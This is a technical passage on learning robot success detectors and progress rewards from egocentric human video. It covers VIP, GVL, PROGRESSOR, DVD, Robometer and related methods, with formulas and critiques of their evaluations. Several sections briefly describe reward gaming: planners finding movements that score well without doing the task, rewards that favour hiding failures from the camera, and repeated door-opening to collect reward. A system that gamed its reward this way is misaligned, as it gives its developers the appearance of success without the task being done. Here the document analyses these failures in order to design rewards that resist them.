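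**A second camera** can show what the wearer's hands hide or what happens after the wearer looks away. Ego-Exo4D contains skilled activities filmed from first-person and outside views at the same time, so it could be used to measure the benefit. Video from a kitchen with a fixed camera would no longer be in-the-wild footage, but the camera could still help with labelling. Annotators could judge the outcome from both views, while the detector trained on the first-person view alone. They could also mark the clips in which only the outside camera shows the outcome. Extra cameras on the headset would be less intrusive. The EgoTools recording device has four cameras, but the benchmark's video comes from only one, so the results don't show whether the others would help.

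### Allowing "cannot tell"

If none of this recovers the evidence, the detector can decline to answer. Suppose 30 clips in a balanced set of 100 hide the outcome, and the detector is right on 90% of the others. If it has to answer every time, it will get about 78 right. If it answers "cannot tell" on exactly those 30, it will be right on 90% of the clips it judges. Any report of its accuracy must also give the share of clips it answered, because skipping hard clips could raise its accuracy.

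"Cannot tell" labels are hard to get. In Tateno and colleagues' experiment, people said they couldn't tell the action in 11% of the clips with the object removed, but they chose the wrong verb in 36%. Although some of those errors came from overlapping verbs, people evidently guess wrong more often than they say they are unsure. Even careful question writers miss ambiguity. When other annotators checked 250 of the EgoTools questions, they flagged 14 as ambiguous or as having several plausible answers.

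Developers could make examples by taking clips with a known outcome and removing the frames that show it. The detector should output "cannot tell" for the shortened clip and the correct outcome for the full one. Developers could also have the detector abstain whenever its estimated probability of success is close to 50%, but this works only if the estimate is close to 50% when the clip doesn't show enough. A detector that relies on hand movements may give a high probability that a jar is closed even if the lid is never visible.

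How to handle the unanswered clips depends on their use. A team filtering demonstrations can discard them, though it will lose some good data. A team comparing two robot policies can have a person judge them, since dropping them would favour a policy that tends to block the camera when it fails. When the verdict is used as a reward, "cannot tell" also needs a value. If that value is higher than the one for "no", training will favour behaviour that hides failures from the camera.

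## Training on the order of frames instead of success labels

Success labels, failed attempts and "cannot tell" labels all require human effort or a model that may be wrong, but the order of frames is already recorded in the video. If someone serves ice cream successfully, frames near the end usually show the task closer to completion than frames near the start. A developer can therefore train a progress model to predict how late a frame comes, without anyone defining what a finished bowl looks like. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe a line of methods that use the time elapsed in a successful demonstration as a proxy for progress.

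### Labelling a clip by the clock

The simplest target, which ReWiND uses for the forward part of its videos, gives frame *t* of *T* a progress of *t* ÷ *T*.

Suppose a ten-second clip shows the camera wearer putting a ball of ice cream in a bowl. The first ball falls back into the tub. The second reaches the bowl at 6 seconds, and the wearer spends the rest of the clip putting the tub away. The table compares the label with the true progress, where a ball on the scoop counts as half the task.

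| Time | What the camera shows | Label | True progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The scoop is above the tub | 0% | 0% |
| 2 s | A ball is on the scoop | 20% | 50% |
| 3 s | The ball has fallen back into the tub | 30% | 0% |
| 4.5 s | A second ball is on the scoop | 45% | 50% |
| 6 s | The ball is in the bowl | 60% | 100% |
| 8 s | The wearer closes the tub | 80% | 100% |
| 10 s | The tub is in the freezer | 100% | 100% |

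Between 2 and 3 seconds, the label rises by 10 points while true progress falls by 50. After 6 seconds, the label rises by another 40 points although the bowl doesn't change, so the model learns that closing the tub is part of serving ice cream. A success detector that used these scores with a 90% threshold would reject the full bowl for three seconds.

Cutting the clip at 6 seconds corrects the labels at the end but makes the label for the dropped ball at 3 seconds worse, raising it from 30% to 50%. Someone also has to mark the moment of success, which the method was meant to avoid. Ego4D's POST frames already mark it roughly for some clips. A developer could have the progress label start rising at the PRE frame, reach 100% at the POST frame and stay there, but the failed first try would still be labelled wrongly.

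### How VIP turns distance into a reward

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) learns from the order of Ego4D's frames, without labels or text. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* and trained it on about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each.

VIP's network, written φ, turns a frame into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Given a current frame *o* and a picture *g* of the goal, such as a bowl with ice cream in it, the value of the current frame is

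*V*(*o*; *g*) = −‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The value is 0 at the goal and becomes more negative farther away.

To make this distance follow progress, Ma and colleagues treat the camera wearer as an agent who receives a penalty of 1 for every frame that passes before the goal. The ideal distance is the sum of the remaining penalties, each counted 2% less than the one before. A frame 10 steps from the goal should therefore be at a distance of about 9, and a frame 50 steps away at about 32. Reinforcement learning normally needs a record of the agent's actions, which video lacks. But if each action has one definite result, the problem has a dual form that involves only the values of frames.

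Each training example is a random segment of a clip, with the segment's last frame as the goal. Training minimises

(1 − γ) × mean[−*V*(*o*₀; *g*)] + log mean[exp(*V*(*o*; *g*) + 1 − γ*V*(*o*′; *g*))]

- *o*₀ is the first frame of the segment, and *g* is the last.
- *o* and *o*′ are two neighbouring frames from the segment, with *o*′ the later one.
- γ is the discount factor, 0.98, and the 1 is the penalty for one frame.
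- The means run over the segments in a training batch, exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm.

The main equation in the VIP paper has the opposite sign on the distances inside the exponential, but the paper's pseudocode matches the form given here.

The first part of the formula pulls the start of the segment towards the goal. On its own, it would give every frame the same embedding. The part with the logarithm keeps the frames in order. If *o* is at a distance of 6 from the goal and the next frame is at 5, the exponential is about 0.9. It is 2.4 if the next frame is also at 6, and 6.4 if the next frame is at 7. Training therefore favours embeddings in which each frame is nearer the goal than the frame before.

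A robot's reward for moving from one frame to the next is the change in value:

*R* = *V*(*o*ₜ₊₁; *g*) − *V*(*o*ₜ; *g*)

If the distance to the goal falls from 6 to 5, the reward is +1. If the ball then drops and the distance returns to 6, the reward is −1. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to the overall reduction in distance, so a robot gains nothing by lifting and dropping the ball repeatedly.

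Because any frame can serve as the goal, VIP doesn't need videos that end in success. It learns roughly how long people take to get from one scene to another. However, the distance it learns between two frames is the same in both directions, so slicing an onion counts as being as hard as turning the slices back into a whole onion. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a reversible environment.

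### Adding language: R3M and LIV

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained *R3M* on the same Ego4D clips seven months before VIP, using both frame order and the narrations. For three frames in order, training moves the embedding of the earliest closer to that of the middle frame than to that of the latest, or of a frame from another video. This teaches the network which frames are close in time, but not which is closer to a goal.

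An additional network receives the first frame of a clip, a later frame and the narration, and scores how far the change between the two frames completes the narrated action. Training makes the score higher for later frames than for earlier ones, and higher for the matching video than for others. A clip narrated as "#C scoops the ice cream" is therefore treated as more complete towards the end, whatever the camera wearer is doing by then.

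VIP needs a picture of the goal, which isn't available for a kitchen where the task hasn't been done yet. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement in *LIV* by letting the goal be a sentence. They trained LIV on EPIC-KITCHENS, a first-person dataset from home kitchens with 90,000 annotated segments. LIV keeps VIP's objective for goal images and adds the objective of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to captions. The added objective trains LIV to embed the last frame of each segment close to its own text and far from the text of other segments. This treats the text as a description of the outcome, although a phrase such as "open the fridge" names an action, and the last frame may show the fridge closed again.

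### What these rewards did for robots

Nair and colleagues mainly tested R3M as a robot's visual system, with no reward involved. Across 12 simulated tasks, it raised success by more than 20% over training from scratch and by more than 10% over CLIP. With R3M, a real robot arm in a cluttered apartment succeeded in over half its attempts on average after 20 demonstrations.

VIP's tests used its scores as a reward. In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each seen from three camera angles, a planner tried candidate movements and kept those that VIP scored highest. It solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more candidates. With other networks supplying the reward, more candidates often made the results worse, because the planner found movements that scored well without doing the task. When a robot learned by trial and error, it succeeded in 40% of attempts with VIP's reward and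 in none with the simulator's own yes-or-no signal, using the same visual network.

Ma and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare plain behaviour cloning with a version that gives more weight to movements that earn a high reward. The table shows how many of the ten attempts at each task succeeded.

| Task | VIP, plain copying | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
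| Close a drawer | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Push a bottle | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Total out of 40 | 13 | 34 | 15 |

The two VIP columns use the same visual network and demonstrations, so the rise from 13 to 34 is good evidence that the reward itself helped. But the goal pictures were the last frames of the robot's own demonstrations, so VIP only had to compare images of the same tabletop, not images of different people's kitchens.

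With written goals and no robot data, LIV led to success in 1.3% of attempts in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% in MetaWorld, another robot simulator. Fine-tuning on recordings from each simulator raised these rates to 20.0% and 55.2%. Human video gave LIV a useful starting point, but most of its success in the kitchen depended on data from that simulator.

### Shuffling the frames

By 2025, general-purpose VLMs could estimate progress without any such training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) introduced generative value learning (GVL) in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a written task and the frames of a video, and asked it what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed.

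GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that a frame's position in the input no longer reveals when it occurred in the video. Only the first frame stays in place, because otherwise the shuffled frames of a drawer opening could equally come from a video of a drawer closing. The VLM scores the frames one at a time with its earlier scores in context, which helps keep the scores consistent.

Ma and colleagues then check whether the scores put the frames back in order. Their measure is value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's progress scores and the order of the frames in time. For *n* frames with no tied scores, it is

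VOC = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a frame's place in time and its rank by score. A VOC of 1 means that the two orders match, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and random scores average 0.

The table shows this applied to five frames of the ice cream clip. One model tracks the task accurately, while the other returns the time label regardless of the picture.

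| Time | Place in time | Accurate model | Rank | *d*² | Clock | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 s | 2 | 50% | 3 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 s | 3 | 5% | 2 | 1 | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| 4.5 s | 4 | 55% | 4 | 0 | 45% | 4 | 0 |
| 6 s | 5 | 98% | 5 | 0 | 60% | 5 | 0 |

The clock gets a perfect 1, while the accurate model gets 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9, because it lowered its score when the ball fell.

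The clock would also get a VOC of 1 if the second ball landed on the floor, or if the instruction were to fold a cloth. VOC doesn't depend on the size of the scores either. A model that rates the five frames at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% gets a perfect VOC, even though those scores mean the task has barely begun. For these reasons, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) warn in *TOPReward* that VOC alone can't establish that a score follows the instruction.

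The warning also applies to their own method, TOPReward, which gives a VLM longer and longer opening portions of a video and scores each by the probability that the VLM would answer "True" to the statement that the video completes the task. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, it reaches a VOC of 0.874 on robot demonstrations, compared with 0.218 for GVL. But the frames stay in order and each later score comes from a longer clip, so a model that merely associated longer clips with completion would also get a high VOC. Chen and colleagues therefore tested other instructions on the same videos, and report that the scores depend on the wording and that time alone doesn't explain them.

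Shuffling the frames protects GVL from the simplest version of this problem, since scores based on position in the input would have an average VOC of about 0. But the frames themselves still show signs of passing time. In a home, dirty dishes pile up and the light changes, and a VLM could use either to order the frames without judging the task.

### GVL's results

GVL's VOC was mostly positive on 1,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot demonstrations. LIV's scores for written goals on the same pool were no better than random. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median VOC was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one scored demonstration of the same task.

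Human video could also serve as the example. Ma and colleagues recorded people doing 13 of the two-armed tasks. The average VOC was 0.36 with no example, 0.44 with a human example and 0.54 with a robot example. This suggests that a human example can help a VLM judge a robot's progress, but GVL was still scoring robot videos of staged tasks.

They also turned GVL into a success detector by accepting any attempt with a VOC above 0.5. On six simulated tasks, its accuracy, precision and recall were all 71%. If half the attempts succeeded, as the set-up intended, GVL accepted about 29% of the failures. Such errors are to be expected because the frames are still easy to sort when a robot reaches, grasps and lifts in the right order but then misses the plate.

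For comparison, they asked the same VLM directly whether each attempt had succeeded, as in SuccessVQA but without fine-tuning. They report 62% accuracy, 33% precision and 73% recall. These figures can't all be right if half the attempts succeeded, because the VLM would have had to accept about 1,100 out of every 1,000 attempts. Swapping precision and recall would be consistent with the accuracy and with their remark that the VLM tended to answer "failure". If so, direct questioning missed many successes but accepted fewer failures than GVL did.

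### PROGRESSOR's estimate of its own uncertainty

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues returned to training on human video with *PROGRESSOR*, whose network looks at three frames: a starting frame *i*, a current frame *j* and a goal frame *g*. The target is the current frame's position between the other two:

progress = (*j* − *i*) ÷ (*g* − *i*)

The network predicts progress as a bell curve, whose mean is the most likely value and whose width is the uncertainty. When frames from different stages look alike, as when someone scrubs a pan, a wide curve shows that the estimate isn't reliable. The reward is the mean minus a penalty that grows with the width, so a robot gets a lower reward for reaching scenes where the progress estimate is uncertain.

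Early in training, a robot does many things that no demonstration shows, and the network may score them too highly. PROGRESSOR therefore keeps training the network while the robot learns. For the robot's own attempts, the new target is 90% of the current estimate, so a score of 60% moves towards 54%. The original demonstrations stay in the training data with their full scores. In simulation, this correction helped most on tasks such as opening a door. On a simple reaching task, the robot succeeded early but then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction kept lowering the scores of attempts that were already as good as the demonstrations.

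For the real-robot experiment, PROGRESSOR was trained on about 1.3 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS and then frozen. The robot learned four tasks from 40 demonstrations each, half of which had failed, for example by missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. Weighting the demonstrations with PROGRESSOR's scores gave a higher average success rate than using VIP, R3M, GVL or no weights. VIP and R3M were retrained on the same kitchen footage, which made the comparison of methods fairer but gave VIP less than a third as many frames as it originally had.

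The experiment supports using human video as a source of rewards, but it doesn't test the self-correction, which was switched off. Ayalew and colleagues show the predicted rewards for only one sample clip of human video, which is too little to tell whether the model can judge progress in other people's kitchens.

### When nobody is following a script

Robot demonstrations fit the assumption behind all these methods because an operator starts recording, does one task and stops. A 20-minute first-person recording of a cyclist mending a puncture might not. If she takes a five-minute phone call after removing the wheel, the time label rises by 25 points while the wheel lies on the floor. If she later oils the chain while the glue dries, the drying is progress on the puncture, though the tube looks almost the same, and the oiling is progress on a different task. Time labels can't separate the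 two tasks because "mend the puncture" and "oil the chain" get the same number in every frame.

At minute 17, she finds that the tube still leaks and takes the tyre off again. The label keeps rising even though she is undoing several minutes of work. The camera's battery then runs out, so the last frame, which shows a bare wheel, gets a label of 100%.

Some of these errors average out over many recordings, since phone calls come at different points, but errors that recur at the same point do not. For example, people often put their tools away after finishing a repair, so a model trained on whole recordings will tend to score frames showing a tidy bench above frames showing a mended tyre. Training on more footage would reinforce this tendency.

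VIP avoids the longest interruptions by using short clips, but these often contain only part of a task. Ma and colleagues concede that a random stretch of 50 Ego4D frames may not show one task from start to finish. They counted how often the distance to the last frame increased from one frame to the next, which shouldn't happen if the video shows steady progress. VIP had fewer of these reversals than the other networks they compared, but it had more on Ego4D, the source of its training data, than on robot recordings, where 24% of the steps were reversals. Many of the reversals on Ego4D may be correct, because the wearer was doing something unrelated to the final frame.

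PROGRESSOR can assign high uncertainty to such frames, but its targets still rise steadily with time. Ayalew and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest a model that allows for repeated cycles. Reversed clips, as in ReWiND, at least add examples of falling progress. A developer could use *Ego4D Goal-Step* to test directly, on unstaged video, whether a model's score stays level in the gaps between labelled steps.

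### The case for using time anyway

Despite these objections, the method still needs no one to judge outcomes. VIP trained on 4.3 million Ego4D frames this way, and the same method could use new footage as it arrives. Its labels had all the errors that ordinary video causes, but the resulting reward still raised a real robot's successes from 13 to 34 out of 40.

A further argument comes from the simulated kitchen, where the robot learned nothing from an exact success signal, probably because it almost never finished a task by chance and so had almost no successes to learn from.

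VOC still has some practical value. Ma and colleagues weighted demonstrations by GVL's scores on seven real-world tasks with a two-armed robot. Results improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and got worse on the two with the lowest VOCs, 0.09 and 0.19. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overhead camera that didn't show enough detail. A low VOC on successful demonstrations is therefore a reason not to use a model's scores, although a high VOC doesn't prove that the scores are right.

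Rewards based on how points in the scene move, which also need no success labels, have outperformed time-based ones in at least one comparison. The larger limitation is that the robot results test something narrower than success detection. A score used to weight a demonstration only has to rank movements within one scene, where a constant error makes no difference. Deciding whether a bowl in an unfamiliar kitchen is full enough requires a threshold that works across scenes, which frame order alone can't provide. A developer could pretrain on frame order and then set the threshold with a few hundred labelled successes and failures, far fewer than training a detector from scratch would require.

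## Training on human and robot video together

Developers can also train a reward model for robots on robot video, and Open X-Embodiment alone has about a million recordings. Robot recordings come with a stated task, and some collections include many failures, so they fill two of the largest gaps in Ego4D. But they show few real homes. Several teams have therefore trained one model on both human and robot video, hoping that the human video will help it judge robots in places and on tasks that the robot video doesn't cover.

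### From hands to grippers

A hand scooping ice cream wraps around the handle and hides part of the tub, while a robot gripper holds the scoop between two stiff fingers and its arm blocks a different part of the view. A detector that has learned to recognise the end of a task by the hands withdrawing may also misjudge when a robot has finished.

A head-mounted camera turns towards whatever the wearer is working on. The bowl tends to move to the middle of the picture as the ice cream reaches it, so the framing is a clue to progress. A camera fixed to a table doesn't provide this clue, but it also doesn't turn away from the task. Robot operators also work on one assigned task at a time, unlike Ego4D's camera wearers.

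Mixing human and robot video also creates a shortcut, because a network can easily distinguish them. If nearly all the failures in the training set come from robots, the network can learn that human hands mean success. To avoid this, the training set needs both successes and failures from humans and from robots.

### DVD: do two videos show the same task?

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) tested whether human video helps. Its system, DVD, takes two videos and estimates the probability that they show the same task. The user specifies a task with a video of a person doing it, and the robot's reward is the estimated probability that its own behaviour shows the same task.

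An encoder network turns each video into a list of numbers, and a smaller network compares the two lists. Each training example has three videos: an anchor, another video of the same task and one of a different task. If *R* is the estimated probability of a match, training minimises

−log *R*(anchor, same task) − log(1 − *R*(anchor, different task))

Each of the three videos shows a robot half the time, even though the training set contains far more videos of humans. The network therefore often has to match a robot closing a drawer with a person closing something else in another room. It can't do that by comparing how the scenes look or by checking whether a robot is present.

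To choose what to do, the robot uses another model to predict the video that each of many candidate movements would produce. DVD compares each predicted video with the human demonstration, and the robot carries out the movement whose video matches best.

The human clips come from Something-Something V2, a collection of 220,837 short videos of 174 basic actions. Crowd workers filmed each clip to act out a phrase they were given, such as "closing something", so the footage is staged rather than in-the-wild, despite the paper's title. Each clip shows one action and its label existed before filming, which makes the collection much tidier than Ego4D.

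Chen and colleagues trained DVD on robot video alone and then added human clips of more and more kinds of action, with 853 to 3,170 clips of each. In simulation, the comparison network's training data included none of the three test tasks. The real robot attempted each task 20 times in a toy kitchen it hadn't trained in.

| Training data | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, familiar task | Real robot, unseen task |
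|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movements) | 20.4% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot video only | 32.7% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| With 3 human actions (2 for the real robot) | 41.9% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| With 6 human actions | 44.1% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| With 9 human actions | 55.1% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| With 12 human actions | 46.0% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Human video clearly helped. It also raised success by about 20 percentage points on average in a separate simulated test, where the tasks were familiar but the colours, camera angle or layout could change. But adding more kinds of action didn't steadily improve results. Success was highest with nine kinds in simulation and six on the real robot. With only 20 attempts per result, the differences between six, nine and twelve kinds on the real robot could be due to chance.

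The drop from 55% to 46% in simulation is harder to dismiss because it rests on hundreds of attempts. Nearly all of it comes from one task, closing a drawer, where success fell from 58% to 32%. Training on robot video alone had worked best for the drawer, at 67%, but that version succeeded only 1% of the time at turning a tap. Chen and colleagues suspect that it moved to the same part of the table whatever the task was. The human clips apparently taught DVD to tell tasks apart but made it worse at closing the drawer, which it had been doing by default.

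The experiment doesn't remove human video completely, however. Chen and colleagues pretrained the encoder on all of Something-Something V2 and kept it fixed, apparently in the robot-only version as well. The gain therefore comes from training the comparison network on human clips. The encoder's pretraining data also probably included people performing the "unseen" tasks.

DVD's negative examples all show a different task rather than a failed attempt at the right one. This trains it to recognise a robot closing a drawer, but not to detect that the drawer stopped a centimetre short. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse tasks.

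The DVD experiments also included Concept2Robot, a classifier trained on the same human videos but no robot video. On the real robot, Concept2Robot succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, about the same as random movements. In simulation, its success rate was about 20 percentage points lower than DVD's. Concept2Robot also differs from DVD in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robot video, but it suggests that human video alone wasn't enough. Reducing the robot video from 120 demonstrations per task to 20 lowered DVD's success rate only slightly.

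### Robometer: progress and comparisons

By 2026, the training sets were much larger. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 1,059,370 recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. First-person video from EPIC-KITCHENS makes up 37,030 of them, or 3.5%. Four other sources pair people with robots doing the same tasks. Even if all the recordings in those four showed people, human video would be less than 7% of the total. About 13% of the recordings come from collections that include failed attempts.

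Robometer is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM. In training, it receives a task description and two videos of eight frames each. It estimates progress and success at every frame of the first video, then predicts which video shows the task done better.

For successful recordings, the progress targets are time labels, as in ReWiND. The model spreads its estimate over ten bins between 0 and 1. If *q* is the share of the target in a bin and *p* is the probability the model gives that bin, then

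progress loss = −(mean over frames of Σ *q* log *p*)

where the sum runs over the ten bins. A target that falls between the centres of two bins counts partly towards each. To get a single score, Robometer averages the bin centres, weighted by *p*.

The comparison loss depends only on which video is better. If *P* is the estimated probability that the first one is, then

comparison loss = −log *P* if the first video is better, and −log(1 − *P*) if the second is

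With *P* at 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the first video is better and 1.61 if it isn't. The advantage is that nobody has to grade a failure. If one robot gets the ice cream into the bowl and another drops it on the counter, the developers only need to know that the first did better, not whether the second made 30% or 60% progress.

Liang and colleagues make these pairs from a success and a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task and one of another task, or a video and a partly or fully reversed copy of it.

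A third loss trains the yes-or-no success output. Because operators often keep recording after they finish, the team watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task was complete, typically 80 to 95% of the way through. This took about two minutes per source. After that point, the targets for progress and success stay at 1, which removes some of the error in the time labels.

Robometer uses EPIC-KITCHENS clips only for the comparison loss, because their descriptions and end times were too noisy for the progress and success losses. The dataset has no labelled failures, so its clips can appear only in pairs with different tasks or reversed video. From these pairs, the model learns which action a clip shows and whether it runs forwards, but not what a cook's failed attempt looks like. A kitchen clip can be either the better or the worse video in a pair, which keeps the model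 from treating hands as a sign of success.

### What Robometer gains from its data

Liang and colleagues tested several versions of the model on robot recordings from scenes outside the training set. They used Kendall's tau to compare the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts with the true ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ranking averages 0. The last column gives the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

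| Version | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons or failed attempts | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Full Robometer | 0.64 | 0.32 |

None of the paper's ablations removes only the human video. In the first version, the kitchen clips presumably contributed nothing, because they have no progress targets. Adding the comparison loss raised tau from 0.29 to 0.51, but it made more than 100,000 robot recordings usable for training along with the clips. Because the new loss and the robot recordings may also have raised tau, the human clips might account for some of the gain or none.

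Another version was trained only on RoboReward's data, about 45,000 examples from robots. It reached a tau of 0.55 with no human video in its fine-tuning, and it beat the full model on two of the six test sets. RoboReward's own larger model scored 0.47. Robometer can therefore achieve much of its performance without human video, though the original Qwen model's pretraining data may have included plenty of people. The rise from 0.55 to 0.64 came from over 20 times as many recordings, most of them of robots.

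The most encouraging evidence for everyday footage is a remark in Liang and colleagues' appendix. In early trials, training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped a model predict rewards for robots, while training on EgoDex, another large first-person collection, did not. They suggest that the clutter and variety of home kitchens explain the difference. That would support using footage like Ego4D, but they give no figures for either trial.

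Robometer is useful for judging robots but makes many mistakes. On 100 attempts in new scenes, 70 of which failed, it caught 77% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes on average, for a balanced accuracy of about 74%. The paper's figures for individual tasks imply that it accepted 79% of the successes on average, which would raise the balanced accuracy to 78%. Either result is well above Flamingo's 62% on Ego4D, but the robot attempts had stated tasks and a robot in view throughout.

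Robometer's rewards also helped a robot arm learn to put a bowl on a table. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in no more than 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% using RoboReward. RoboReward produced 45 false success detections during the run, while Robometer produced none. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Training on pairs of different tasks, as Robometer does, should help prevent this error.

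### Comparing two frames

In *EgoTSR++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined Ego4D with EPIC-KITCHENS and two robot collections. They used the robot recordings for controlled changes to objects, EPIC-KITCHENS for varied viewpoints, and Ego4D for unusual combinations of actions and objects.

Each example has an instruction and two frames from the same recording, and the model must choose the frame closer to completion. The correct answer is the later frame. Each pair appears in both orders so that the model can't succeed by always choosing the second frame. Training begins with examples that include written reasoning about what changed between the frames, then continues with a larger number that give only the answer. For frames that are far apart, the examples also list the steps of the task in order.

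On robot recordings, the trained model chose correctly for 92.4% of pairs of pictures taken far apart in time. Its accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points when the pictures were shown in the opposite order, so it had stopped relying on their position. Like GVL, it could still use signs of passing time within the pictures, because the test answers also come from frame order.

The harder test, on which guessing would score 50%, uses recordings in which the robot fails or loses progress and recovers. The model scored 64.1% after training only on successful recordings, and 75.9% after training on examples of failure and recovery as well. These two scores are a better guide than the 92.4% to how well the model would judge a robot that is still learning.

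Yang and colleagues say that their labelling rule suits successful recordings in which progress is roughly steady. Much of Ego4D doesn't meet that condition. The main results are for the whole mixture, so they don't show whether the Ego4D pairs helped, had no effect or added errors that the robot data outweighed.

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used first-person human video, but none from Ego4D. Of its 24 sources, 20 are robot collections, two are simulators, and two, HOI4D and EgoDex, show people handling objects. EgoDex didn't help in Robometer's early trials.

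Three models fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-8B learn from frame order. One predicts which of two frames is better, another estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete. Fine-tuning reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302 and increased the share of estimates within 0.2 of the target from 42% to 51%.

These numbers look weak beside a simple baseline. If the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 possible values, as the training frames are, a program that always answers 0.5 has an average error of

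(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 11 = 0.27

which is lower than the fine-tuned model's. A constant answer would be useless as a reward, though, because it can't distinguish a good movement from a bad one. Wu and colleagues report that their progress scores improved policies in simulation and on all four of their real-robot tasks. The scores evidently contained some useful information about which frames were better, even if the values themselves were far off. But because the baseline is Qwen before any fine-tuning, the improvement in accuracy belongs to all 24 sources together.

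### Rewarding the motion of objects

A door swings open in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper pulls it. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) bases a reward on this similarity. The method starts with first-person videos of people doing one task, such as opening a microwave. Existing software outlines the relevant objects and tracks a grid of points on them through each video. A network then learns to predict where the points will be in the next frame from the current frame, the points' current positions and the fraction of the task's time that has passed.

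When the robot attempts the task, the same software follows the points on its objects. The reward for a step is

reward = Σ max(cos θ, 0)

where θ is the angle between a point's predicted movement and its actual movement, and the sum runs over all the points. Suppose the network predicts that three points on the microwave door will move left. If they move at angles of 0°, 60° and 120° to the prediction, the reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0, or 1.5. If the gripper makes the right pulling motion but misses the handle, the door stays still and the robot earns nothing from it.

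Verghese and Atkeson argue that using point motion handles interruptions better than rewards based on the time left until the goal, such as VIP's. A pause makes every earlier frame seem further from the goal in a time-based method, but with point motion it affects only the predictions for frames during the pause. Using point motion also avoids having to transfer a judgement about a whole scene from a human video to a robot video.

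It also has weaknesses. The formula counts the direction of a movement but not its length, so a tiny nudge in the right direction earns as much as a proper pull. Moving the door back earns zero rather than a penalty, so a robot that repeatedly opened and shut it could in principle collect the reward for each opening. With VIP, the gains and losses would cancel out. With a head-mounted camera, every point in the picture also shifts when the wearer turns, and the network has to handle that movement as well as the object's.

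The reward also doesn't show whether the task was completed. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining it with a model such as RoboReward, which could detect success at the end of an attempt while point motion guides the earlier steps. They treat the two as complementary, and chose VIP as their main comparison because it also learned from a large amount of first-person human video.

Their robot began with a policy trained on ten demonstrations, and an hour of practice with the new reward raised its success rate by more than 30%. Across several tasks in simulation and on the real robot, the method matched or outperformed the earlier approaches they compared it with. This is good evidence for tracking objects instead of counting time. However, VIP also learned from human video, so beating it shows that Verghese and Atkeson found a better way to use such footage. It doesn't show how much the footage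 adds, and neither does the gain over the starting policy, which includes the effect of an hour's practice.

### Measuring the human contribution

In their survey of robot learning from egocentric video, Wang and colleagues caution that gains from mixed data can't be credited to the human video alone, and they list controlled evaluation among the field's open problems. A fairer test than deleting the human clips would be to replace them with the same number of robot clips and retrain the model, because deletion also makes the training set smaller. Repeating this with, say, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 human clips would show whether adding more of them helps.

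The test would also need many more attempts than DVD's 20 per task. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points around a 50% success rate takes about 400 attempts for each version of the model. Collecting these attempts on a real robot would be slow and expensive, but every version could score the same 400 recordings if they included real failures.

Such a test should also compare different kinds of human video. DVD's gains came from clips people acted out on request, and Robometer's kitchen footage was too noisy for two of its three losses. Training one version on acted clips and another on the same number of Ego4D clips would show whether the variety of everyday footage makes up for its poorer labels.

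## Testing the detector and deciding what it can be used for

A single accuracy figure won't show whether the detector recognises outcomes or relies on a shortcut. Each of the checks below catches a different fault. Their order matters because an early mistake, such as using footage of the same kitchen for both training and testing, makes every later result unreliable.

### Separating the footage and the errors

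The developer should first hold out whole people and places as well as whole videos. Du and colleagues took their Ego4D test clips from held-out videos, but one wearer could record for up to ten hours and may appear in several videos. If a cook has videos in both the training and test sets, the detector can rely on a familiar worktop or on the cook's habit of finishing with the scoop in the sink. Comparing its accuracy on familiar people and on new people in new homes shows how much it depends on such details.

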